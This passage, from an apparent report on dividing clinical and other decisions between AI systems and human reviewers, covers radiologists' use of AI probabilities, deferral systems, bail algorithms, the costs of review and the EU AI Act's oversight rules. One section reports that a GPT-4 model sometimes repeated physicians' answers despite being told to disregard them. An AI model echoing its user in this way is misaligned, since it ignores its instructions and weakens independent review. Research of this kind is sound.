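To apply the rule, a hospital has to know how accurate each arrangement is on each kind of case. Agarwal and colleagues, whose paper they last revised in November 2025, measured this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists worked under four conditions:

- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray and the AI's probabilities
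- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results)
- all three.

The AI used only the X-ray. For each possible finding, the radiologist gave a probability that it was present and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

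Most of the radiologists (159) saw different patients in each condition. Another 33 judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The last 35 judged 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Only the second and third groups let researchers measure how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when she sees the AI's.

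The AI's AUROC, a measure of how well it tells patients with a finding from those without, was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's probability with the AI's reached 0.88. So the radiologists' probabilities added useful information, although most radiologists would have improved by copying the AI.

They did neither very well. When they saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history did help, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the correct answers by 4%.

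The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI's advice when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave a middling one. Radiologists who were unsure without the advice also did better with it, while those who were confident without it that a finding was absent did worse.

### Two mistakes in using the AI's probability

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. One is automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight. They estimate that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own opinion 0.87, when both weights should be 1. The weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, so a flag that should multiply the odds of disease by 9 multiplies them by only 9<sup>0.26</sup>, or about 1.8. If the flag is new evidence, a radiologist who puts a patient's chance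 of disease at 10% should raise it to 50%. With these weights, she raises it to only 21%.

The other mistake is to treat the AI's opinion as entirely new evidence when the radiologist and the AI have read the same X-ray. Suppose that a finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a cloudy patch and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. A lower figure from the same evidence is a reason to lower her own. But if she treats it as separate evidence, 30% counts in favour of the finding because it is three times the average. With the estimated weights, she raises her probability to 59%. The real radiologists also raised their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although correct use of the information would on average have lowered them.

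The second mistake does the damage. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist who underweights the AI, but makes no other mistake, never does worse with it on average. She moves in the right direction and stops too soon, so whenever she changes her decision, the change is the one she should make. If she ignores the overlap, she can move too far or the wrong way. The researchers sorted judgements by what ignoring the overlap would do to them:

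| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of judgements | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Error here means the gap between the stated probability and the correct answer (0 or 1), and it averaged about 0.22 across the experiment. Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero, because the AI made a quarter of the judgements substantially more accurate and the rest slightly less accurate.

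### How the cases divide

The rule also needs a cost ratio. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the ratio mentioned earlier, one half, from the radiologists' probabilities and recommendations. They set the cost of the radiologist's time at $10 per patient, about what they had paid, and calculated the cheapest way to divide cases when checking for airspace opacity, using many possible dollar costs for a missed case.

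If an error is priced below about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As the price rises, radiologists should take more of the cases where the AI is unsure, up to about half of all cases, and should decide most of these without seeing the AI's opinion. This follows from the two mistakes. Radiologists with the AI's advice still do worse than the AI alone when it is confident, and they do better without its advice when it is unsure. The division of cases that minimises error would lead to fewer costly errors than having radiologists read every case, and would save $5 of their time per patient.

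Suppose each missed case costs $10,000. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's advice with their own assessments, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone, and radiologists with AI advice would decide the rest. The finding that doctors and AI should mostly work separately therefore depends on how these radiologists used the advice, which training might change.

The experiment's assumptions limit how far a hospital can copy its division of cases. The experiment varies the cost of a missed case but always sets the cost of a false alarm at half that amount. At $10,000 per missed case, a false alarm therefore costs $5,000, which seems far too much if it leads only to another scan. At the running example's ratio of one tenth, it would cost $1,000, and the best division could be quite different. The calculation also uses the average radiologist, but 22% of the radiologists were better than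 the AI and should presumably keep more cases.

The AI model dates from 2019 and was trained on about 224,000 X-rays. A newer model that also uses the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage.

The correct answers came from five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. This avoids relying on follow-up tests that only some patients had, and the main results held under several other definitions of the correct answer. But if all five experts missed a finding that the AI detected, the detection was counted as an AI error. This matters most when people and AI disagree, and those are the cases this method is supposed to allocate.

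### The same problem in fact-checking

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) designed a division of cases and then tested it. Members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, with help from GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability that each of 30 statements was true, and the researchers measured how often people were right at each probability. The AI's own accuracy can be calculated from its probabilities if they are accurate. For example, if it rates statements 80% likely to be true, answering "true" is right 80% of the time.

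People did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. At 50%, where the AI can only guess, they were right 62% of the time. The best division therefore gives people the middle range and the AI everything else. A second stage, with new participants, tested this and other arrangements:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
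| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people alone otherwise | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people who see its probability otherwise | 74.9% |

As with the radiologists, dividing the cases worked better than giving people advice on all of them. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases they kept made almost no difference, which makes sense when all those probabilities are close to 50%. This result may not carry over to medicine. Where a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the AI's probabilities for the doctor's cases range from about 1% to 31%, and a doctor who can use that information would benefit from knowing which end of the range a patient is near.

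The reason people underused the AI was also different. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6. Correcting their overconfidence in themselves would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite. If so, training for radiologists should concentrate on what the AI adds rather than on making them humbler.

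*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the 2024 review, suggests that people may combine AI advice with their own judgement better if they are told the correct answer after each case. The fact-checkers were told the correct answer after every statement but still did worse than the AI when the AI was confident. Thirty or forty statements may be too few to learn from.

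As AI improves, the best division of work gives people fewer statements to judge. In August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used the same measurements of people to estimate results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. The AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time, while people who saw its probability for every statement would be right only 83.0% of the time. The best division would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy to just 86.7%. Nobody tested this version with real participants, and the estimates depend on people responding to a stated probability in the same way whichever AI it comes from.

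### Learning when to defer

A hospital can also have a computer learn from past cases how to divide new ones between the AI and clinicians. Passing a case from the AI to a human is called deferral. Google researchers and their colleagues published an early medical example, CoDoC, in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC used the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the patient's true condition. It learned at which scores clinicians had been more reliable than the AI, and then passed new cases with those scores to a clinician. CoDoC didn't need the image, so a hospital could add it to an AI whose inner workings were hidden. On past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

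CoDoC's approach addresses the right question, because the AI's uncertainty is a reason to defer to the clinician only if the clinician is likely to do better. But it needs many cases in which clinicians judged without the AI and the correct diagnosis was later established. In the radiologists' experiment, so few X-rays had an AI probability above 80% that Agarwal and colleagues could not reliably estimate whether the AI or the radiologists did better on them. Clinicians may also behave differently once the AI has taken the easy cases. A radiologist who knows that every X-ray on her list is difficult may raise more alarms than she did on the cases used to learn the rule.

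*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) starts from the AI's uncertainty instead. In the United States, nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from dead donors never reach a patient, often because they deteriorate while coordinators offer them to one candidate after another. A coordinator can place a kidney faster by skipping people at the front of the queue, but this is unfair to them. The AI estimates the chance that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers.

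The researchers treat skipping the queue needlessly as half as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in it. By the same reasoning as for the treatment threshold, keeping the kidney in the queue then does less harm on average if its chance of early acceptance is at least two-thirds. The AI can only estimate that chance, so two simple models each give a range of plausible values. If the whole range is on one side of two-thirds, the model recommends an action. If the range includes two-thirds, either action could be the less harmful one, so the model abstains. The system defers when both models abstain or when they recommend opposite actions.

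Of 21,574 kidneys that the models had not seen, the system resolved 93.5% and deferred 6.5%. This approach is sensible because it avoids sending experts cases where the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. A kidney with a plausible range of 75% to 95% is quite uncertain, but every value in that range leads to the same action.

However, the study doesn't show that deferral helps, because the deferred kidneys went to a more complex model rather than to people. A "resolved" case can also be wrong, because the range describes the average for similar kidneys. If 80% of a group finds a taker early, the system treats the whole group as resolved, keeps them all in the queue and is wrong about one in five. The system would have flagged about 70% of the reasonable-quality kidneys that were discarded.

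An AI trained on past decisions can also learn the mistakes in them. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the models' 113 rules with published research and mark those that experts should reconsider. They describe this check as exploratory, but it addresses learned mistakes that no measure of the AI's uncertainty can detect, since a model can repeat a mistake with high confidence.

### When people disagree about the costs

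All these divisions depend on prices that people dispute. Instead of settling on one, a hospital can calculate the cost ratio at which the preferred arrangement changes. If one arrangement misses fewer patients and another raises fewer false alarms, the break-even cost ratio is

extra missed cases under the second / extra false alarms under the first

The first arrangement is better below this ratio, and the second is better above it. People then only have to agree on whether their own ratio is above or below this value.

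Adding the cost of human time makes the break-even point also depend on the price of a missed case. Suppose a hospital using the AI that misses 15 of 100 ill patients also has a doctor read all 1,000 cases, at $10 each, and treats anyone whom either flags. This prevents 12 missed cases and adds 81 false alarms if their errors are independent, or prevents 5 and adds 40 if the errors overlap as in the earlier example. The table gives the price of a missed case above which the doctor's reading is worth paying for.

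| Cost ratio | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $960 | $2,400 |
| 0.05 | $1,300 | $3,300 |
| 0.10 | $2,600 | $10,000 |
| 0.12 | $4,400 | $50,000 |
| 0.15 | Never | Never |

If a missed case costs $5,000, two people who put the ratio at 0.02 and 0.10 would both pay for the doctor when errors are independent, but they would disagree when errors overlap. No amount of data on accuracy would resolve that disagreement.

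Outside medicine, the outcomes needed for this calculation are often missing. A judge who demands cash bail can't learn what the accused would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to compare arrangements despite this gap. In a Wisconsin county, a judge received an algorithm's recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random. Demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well is a false alarm, and releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime is a missed case.

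Researchers can count missed cases, because they happen among people the judge released. They can't count false alarms directly, but they can work out the difference in false alarms between the two groups. Because cases were randomly assigned, both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge correctly releases 3 more of these people per hundred cases with the algorithm's help, he must be demanding needless bail from 3 fewer.

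The data are less informative about letting the algorithm decide alone. In 7–9% of cases it recommended release where the judge demanded bail, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released without it. The researchers therefore calculate the best and worst results the algorithm could have had, and test at each cost ratio whether the judge or the algorithm does better across that whole range.

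The recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. According to the 2024 preprint of the same paper, based on 1,891 cases, the judge was clearly better than the algorithm alone if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. The algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. If a violent crime is considered ten times as bad as needless bail, a ratio of 0.1, these data don't show which is better. This result is still more useful than a comparison of accuracy, which would have favoured the judge by treating the two errors as equally bad.

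Hospitals face the same gap whenever only flagged patients get a definitive test. They too could use both the random assignment and the best and worst cases.

### Confident misses that no human sees

If the AI decides its confident cases alone, most of the remaining errors may be ones that no person had a chance to catch. In the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.3% of statements would still get the wrong label. People are right about two-thirds of the time on the statements they would receive, and their mistakes would make up only about a third of those errors. The other two-thirds would be among the statements that the AI labelled alone. Some of these are not real errors, since the database was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of 20 disagreements with the AI that were checked.

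Leaving such errors uncorrected can be the right choice. Suppose the AI clears 700 of the 1,000 patients and 0.5% of those are ill, so it misses 3 or 4. If the doctor from the first table read all 700 cases, she would find about 3 of them, which would save 28 units. She would also raise 70 false alarms, which would cost 70 units. The hospital would do better to leave these patients to the AI, even without counting her pay.

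But if 2% of the cleared patients are ill, the AI misses 14. The doctor would find 11 of them, which would save 112 units, while her false alarms would add 69. The decision to leave her out therefore depends on how well calibrated the AI's lowest scores are, and errors there are rare and hard to count. It also depends on the missed patients being no sicker than average. In the German breast-screening study, the cancers that the AI missed tended to be more aggressive than the extra ones it found. If the same is true of the patients an AI clears alone, each missed case should count for more than 10 units.

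Hospitals may also fear these misses for reasons unrelated to how sick the patients are. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, study errors that happen only because someone used AI. They give the example of Cruise, a General Motors company whose driverless taxis had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars in San Francisco, according to a 2023 comparison. About a week after that comparison, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. A human driver would probably not have done that. California withdrew the company's licence, and about a year later General Motors gave up on the business.

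Lehner and Yeo illustrate the same problem with invented figures for cancer diagnosis. With AI, doctors find 25 cancers per 1,000 patients that they would have missed alone, but miss 10 that they would have found. Measured by outcomes, the average value per patient rises from 0.18 to 0.40 on the paper's scale. But reviews uncover 80% of the misses that the AI caused and only 1% of the cases in which it prevented one, and each uncovered miss brings blame and possibly a lawsuit. After subtracting those penalties, the value to the hospital is only 0.15, so it would rather not use the AI.

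A missed cancer does the same harm to the patient whether a doctor or the AI missed it, so these penalties don't belong in the error cost. A hospital that includes them will give doctors cases that the AI handles better. The taxi example shows why a hospital might still include them, since one shocking error can end a programme that prevents many ordinary errors.

A hospital can reasonably insist on knowing how many patients the AI wrongly clears. Waiting for those patients to return would undercount them, because some will go to another hospital or fall ill years later. The hospital could instead give doctors a random sample of cleared cases without telling them what the AI concluded. In a sample of 2,000, the doctor above would find about 8 ill patients if 0.5% of cleared patients are ill and about 32 if 2% are, a difference too large to be due to chance. The readings would cost $20,000,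 and she would also raise about 200 false alarms that someone would have to resolve.

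## Designing human review that catches errors

Human review means a person checks an AI's output and can change or reject it. For example, a doctor might reread X-rays that an AI has cleared, or a GP might approve an AI's draft letter to a patient. Both kinds of review take a doctor's time and may miss errors.

### What a reviewer needs

The AI read the GP's notes on the man with the two-month cough and put bronchitis at the top of its list. A colleague who reviews that suggestion by reading the same notes will probably approve it, because the notes don't mention that he has lost weight. She could catch the error by asking him a question the GP didn't ask. She might also catch it by writing down her own list of diagnoses before looking at the AI's. A reviewer therefore needs either information the AI lacks or a judgement formed independently of it.

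A reviewer needs enough time, and the authority to act on what she finds. If she can only approve or reject the diagnosis, she can't order the X-ray that would settle it. She also needs a reason to look hard at each case, because when an AI is right 95% of the time, she can match that accuracy in less time by approving everything.

### What a review is worth

The value of a review is what it saves minus what it costs:

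value of review = cost of errors caught − cost of correct outputs spoiled − cost of time spent

The AI that misses 15 of the 100 ill patients and raises 90 false alarms makes errors costing 240 units. Suppose a doctor reviews all 1,000 of its decisions, and each review takes £45 of her time, or 0.03 units at the exchange rate used earlier.

| What the reviewer does | Number | Units |
|---|---|---|
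| Catches the AI's missed cases | 6 of 15 | +60 |
| Removes the AI's false alarms | 30 of 90 | +30 |
| Clears ill patients the AI had detected | 2 of 85 | −20 |
| Flags healthy patients the AI had cleared | 10 of 810 | −10 |
| Spends time | 1,000 reviews | −30 |
| **Total** | | **+30** |

A hospital that counted only the 36 errors caught would value the review at 90 units, three times its real worth. The benefit can also easily become a loss. If reading 1,000 mostly correct decisions makes the doctor less attentive and she catches half as many errors, the review produces a net loss of 15 units. If the developer halves the AI's error rate and she catches the same share of the remaining errors, the net loss is about 17. A review that is worthwhile today may therefore not be worth keeping after the next software update, unless the hospital finds a cheaper way to do it.

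### Who judges first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared consulting an AI before and after making one's own diagnosis. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. The other group answered first, using their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its reply. In both groups, the AI could also compare the two opinions and comment on the differences.

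| Arrangement | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% | not reported |
| AI second | 82% | 11 min 28 s |
| AI first | 85% | 10 min 31 s |
| AI alone | 87% | not applicable |

Physicians did better with the AI whether or not they saw its answer first. The 3-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would matter most to a patient, and that difference was significant.

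Whether the AI should go first may depend on the task. In the trial, GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial therefore shows which order gets more out of a good AI, but a reviewer's job is to notice when the AI is wrong. Reviewers may do that better if they form their own answer first. In the Columbia experiment on skin disease, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

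The revisions in the AI-second group let us compare the gains and losses from having an AI check a physician's work. Each case was worth up to 4 points for the final diagnosis and next steps. After reading the AI's reply, physicians gained 102 points across 52 cases and lost 13 points across 12 others, while their scores on 83 cases stayed the same. The gains far outweighed the losses, although some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case twice. The 75% baseline is the same group's score before they saw the AI's reply, and nobody tested a second look without AI.

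A drawback of letting the physician answer first is that the model may repeat her answer. In this trial, as described in the first section, the AI's list contained all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI answered second and 3% when it answered first. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of sampled cases when the AI answered second and 24% when it answered first. The physician's answer sometimes swayed the model even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer. The 3% is surprisingly low for physicians who had just read the AI's suggestions, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

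Software could avoid both kinds of copying by giving the model the case without the physician's answer, storing the model's reply, and revealing it only after the physician has committed to an answer. Some physicians in the AI-second group accidentally kept their answers from the model by pasting in only the case.

An independent opinion can correct an error only if the person who made the error accepts it. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior hormone specialists diagnosed 82 difficult cases, then diagnosed them again after reading an AI's opinion. The AI's first choice was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone. When a specialist had been wrong and the AI had suggested something else, the specialist corrected the error 35% to 47% of the time, depending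 on the person. The specialists also sometimes switched to wrong suggestions.

### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning can give the reviewer a reason to check the AI's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), from the team that had earlier planted errors in ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians were a control group and saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

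The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging because the earlier trial had shown that training alone leaves physicians exposed to bad advice. But half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with wrong recommendations, it was about 15 points in each. The average gain would then be under 1 point with an AI that made such errors in one case in 20, and a few false warnings about sound advice could cancel it. The treatment group also got the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

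The traffic light may work less well on an AI's own mistakes than on errors inserted by researchers. Other language models have a good chance of detecting an error inserted into ChatGPT's answer, because nothing in the case leads them to the same error. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, the cause may be something misleading in the case. The other models may then make the same mistake, and the light would be green. A hospital should test the signal on real errors before relying on it.

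The way reviewers are told about an AI's accuracy can also affect how often they follow its wrong advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice that was systematically wrong for some samples. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. These statements mean the same thing, but the students who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later classified samples without it.

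A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased had a similar effect in the second experiment. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. People with AI advice made more errors than this group even after a warning, which shows that a warning removes only part of the harm. The comparison puts AI advice at a disadvantage, however, because counting colours is easy and people had little to gain from advice. Together, the two studies support replacing "right 80% of the time" with "wrong in one case in five" and adding a signal specific to the case.

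### Which cases to review

A hospital can review every case, a random sample, or only the cases that meet a criterion such as low confidence or disagreement between doctor and AI. The next table compares these three options for the reviewer in the worked example, assuming that the AI's 200 least certain decisions contain two-thirds of its errors and half of the correct decisions that the reviewer would wrongly change.

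| Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random 200 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Least certain 200 | 60 | 15 | 6 | 39 |

Reviewing only the 200 least certain cases is worth more than reviewing all 1,000, even though it catches fewer errors. The other 800 contain so few mistakes that checking them costs 9 units more than it saves. This advantage depends on the AI's confidence predicting its errors well. If it did not predict them, the 200 cases would be no better than a random sample, and the value of reviewing them would fall from 39 units to 6.

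Random review catches less than a third as many errors per hour as reviewing the least certain cases, but of the two cheaper options, only random review can find errors made with high confidence. In the example, five of the 15 missed cases are among the 800 that a low-confidence trigger would never send for review. A hospital therefore has reason to combine the two, using the trigger to correct errors and a small random sample to check that the trigger works.

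Timing also matters, because a check before treatment can prevent harm, while a later one can only limit it and show the hospital what to fix. In Utah's acne programme, doctors check only the first 100 prescriptions in advance. Relying on later checks is acceptable for an acne cream but would not be for a suspected stroke.

When a review turns up a disagreement, the physician who made the original judgement is the cheapest person to settle it, but she has an opinion to defend. In simulations by Berger and colleagues, a second doctor who judged the case without seeing either answer did better. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, sends questions it can't answer to several nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. If three of them were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The gain shrinks if they all find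 the same questions hard, and whether it justifies two more people's time depends on the consequences of a wrong answer.

### Physicians who review the AI's draft later

The most cautious form of review is to watch the AI as it works. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, a physician followed all 100 conversations between patients and Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, in real time. A general practitioner rated each reply from Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, within 15 minutes and could edit the replies or take over the conversation. Both arrangements occupy a doctor for as long as the patient is talking. The AMIE study also did not test the most dangerous situation, since none of the 100 patients went on to emergency care.

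In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried a cheaper arrangement. Their version of AMIE questions the patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A separate program checks each reply and rewrites any that breaks this rule. When AMIE has enough information, it ends the conversation and writes a structured note with a diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads the note later, alongside the full transcript. She can edit anything before sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

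The researchers tested this with 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of the three was allowed to give advice. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and another 19 physicians rated the notes before and after the review.

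| Who took the history | Top diagnosis correct | Warning signs asked about | Reviewer sent the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 81.7% | 64.2% | 93.3% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 51.7% | 93.3% |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, though the comparison is approximate because the figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study. The humans compared with AMIE were also at a disadvantage, since they had no training in taking histories by text or without giving advice.

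The review did little to improve AMIE's diagnoses. Independent raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The edits were worthwhile only if each improvement mattered more than about three times as much as each deterioration, which is possible. Reviewers often added an urgent referral or a missing test, and they corrected details that AMIE had got wrong. In one case, AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Other edits only shortened the notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and raters may have marked these down even though they would not have harmed any patient.

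Still, this result is expected given the needs described at the start of this section. The reviewers had the same transcript as AMIE and could not question the patient themselves. They also read AMIE's conclusion before reaching their own. In interviews, they asked for options beyond sending the message or requesting a follow-up, such as ordering a test or calling the patient directly. They said editing the notes was mentally demanding, often because the text had to suit several readers, such as the patient, other clinicians and billing staff. Vedadi and colleagues also acknowledge that, because the notes were already this good, edits had more room to worsen them than to improve them.

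The study found overconfidence among the early-career physicians who took histories. They were more confident in their diagnoses and plans than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were, but their diagnoses and plans were no more complete. The study did not find overconfidence among the reviewers, who rated the importance of their edits rather than their own confidence. The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances, yet the independent raters found no significant improvement in diagnoses or plans. Either the reviewers overestimated what their changes achieved or the raters' scale did not capture it.

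### What the official rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. As set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

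These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI-enabled medical devices still count as high-risk, but the starting date for them has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems in the categories listed in the Act's Annex III, the date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, made these changes. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by that update.

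The Commission may also limit these duties before they start. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows it to limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where product-safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization both recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it. The paper also says that much of the AI now in use, such as risk scores that hospitals build themselves and general-purpose chatbots in primary care, is often unregulated.

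None of this guarantees that a review works. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, and Vicente and Matute note that current laws don't define what counts as adequate supervision. A hospital could meet the requirement to keep staff aware of automation bias by putting a warning on the screen. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who got a warning still did worse than those without AI. A more useful rule would require the developer or the hospital to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change.

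### Whether a clinician can verify the output

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinicians can't serve as the final safeguard. They describe a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI flags as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be blamed if the AI proves right. The screen doesn't show why the AI disagrees with her. She is already short of time, yet she is expected to do this for every patient and every tool.

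The objection holds for this kind of output. The specialist can see that she disagrees with the AI, but examining its answer more closely won't show her who is right.

Other outputs are much easier to check because the reviewer can compare them with a reliable source. One physician in the trial by Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI had reported a fever when the case recorded a temperature of 99.6 °F, below the usual cut-off. AMIE's reviewers could compare each statement in a note with the transcript beside it, and interviews and examples suggest that they consistently corrected invented details. Designers can extend this approach by having an AI link each claim to the line in the record that supports it. However, checking claims against the record won't reveal questions that nobody asked the patient.

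Where no such source exists, the reviewer needs a way to get new evidence. Suppose the thyroid specialist puts the chance of cancer at 2%, and the AI is as accurate as reader B and has found something she did not. Its flag raises the chance to about 16%. At the running example's prices, that is inside the testing range, so ordering another test or asking a colleague to scan the patient again is cheaper than accepting or overriding the flag. If the AI has only reacted to features she has already judged harmless, the chance stays near 2% and she can reasonably leave the cyst alone. A tool that showed which part of the image prompted the flag would help her tell the two situations apart. The screen should also let her request another test or scan, because she is more likely to need that option than "accept" or "override".

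## How legal liability changes clinicians' decisions

If the thyroid specialist overrides the AI and the cyst turns out to be cancer, a lawyer can find the AI's flag in the patient's record. In the running example so far, the doctor has tried only to minimise harm to her patients. In practice, doctors also respond to risks to themselves, such as a lawsuit, a complaint to the licensing board or damage to their reputation.

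### When the doctor's costs differ from the patient's

Suppose that when a doctor overrides the AI's flag and misses a case, she loses 10 units and the patient loses another 10. If she gives both losses equal weight, a missed case counts as a loss of 20 units, and her treatment threshold for flagged patients falls from 1/11 (9%) to 1/21 (about 5%).

In the earlier example with 1% prevalence and an AI as accurate as reader B, flagged patients have about an 8% chance of disease. Without a further test, the doctor should treat none of them, but her new threshold leads her to treat all 108 flagged patients per 1,000 people, 99 of whom are healthy. This leaves patients 9 units worse off than if she treated no one, while she avoids 90 units of personal cost.

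For these patients, any personal cost above 1 unit would change her decision. Ten units, at the £1,500 per unit used earlier, is £15,000 per missed case. That is far more than the average malpractice payout per error, which her insurer would usually pay anyway. But a doctor who dreads being sued may not base her decisions on the average payout.

When the doctor can order a test, liability mainly leads to defensive testing, or testing to reduce legal risk rather than to help the patient. The same 10-unit penalty lowers the probability of disease at which she starts testing from 2.2% to about 1.1%. For 1,000 flagged patients with a 1.5% chance of disease, being sent home without a test costs them 150 units in total. Testing them all costs about 214 units, made up of 100 for the tests, 99 for needless treatment and 15 for cases the test misses. But with the penalty included, the doctor sees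 a cost of 300 units for sending them home, so she orders the tests.

Liability can also have the opposite effect, depending on which mistakes bring blame. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), Richard Anderson, who runs a large malpractice insurer, argues that physicians can put themselves in legal jeopardy by departing from standard care on an AI's advice. If each needless treatment given on an AI's advice added 1 unit to the doctor's personal losses, and missed cases added nothing, her threshold would rise to 2/12, or 17%, and more ill patients would go untreated.

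### Radiologists who miss what the AI flagged
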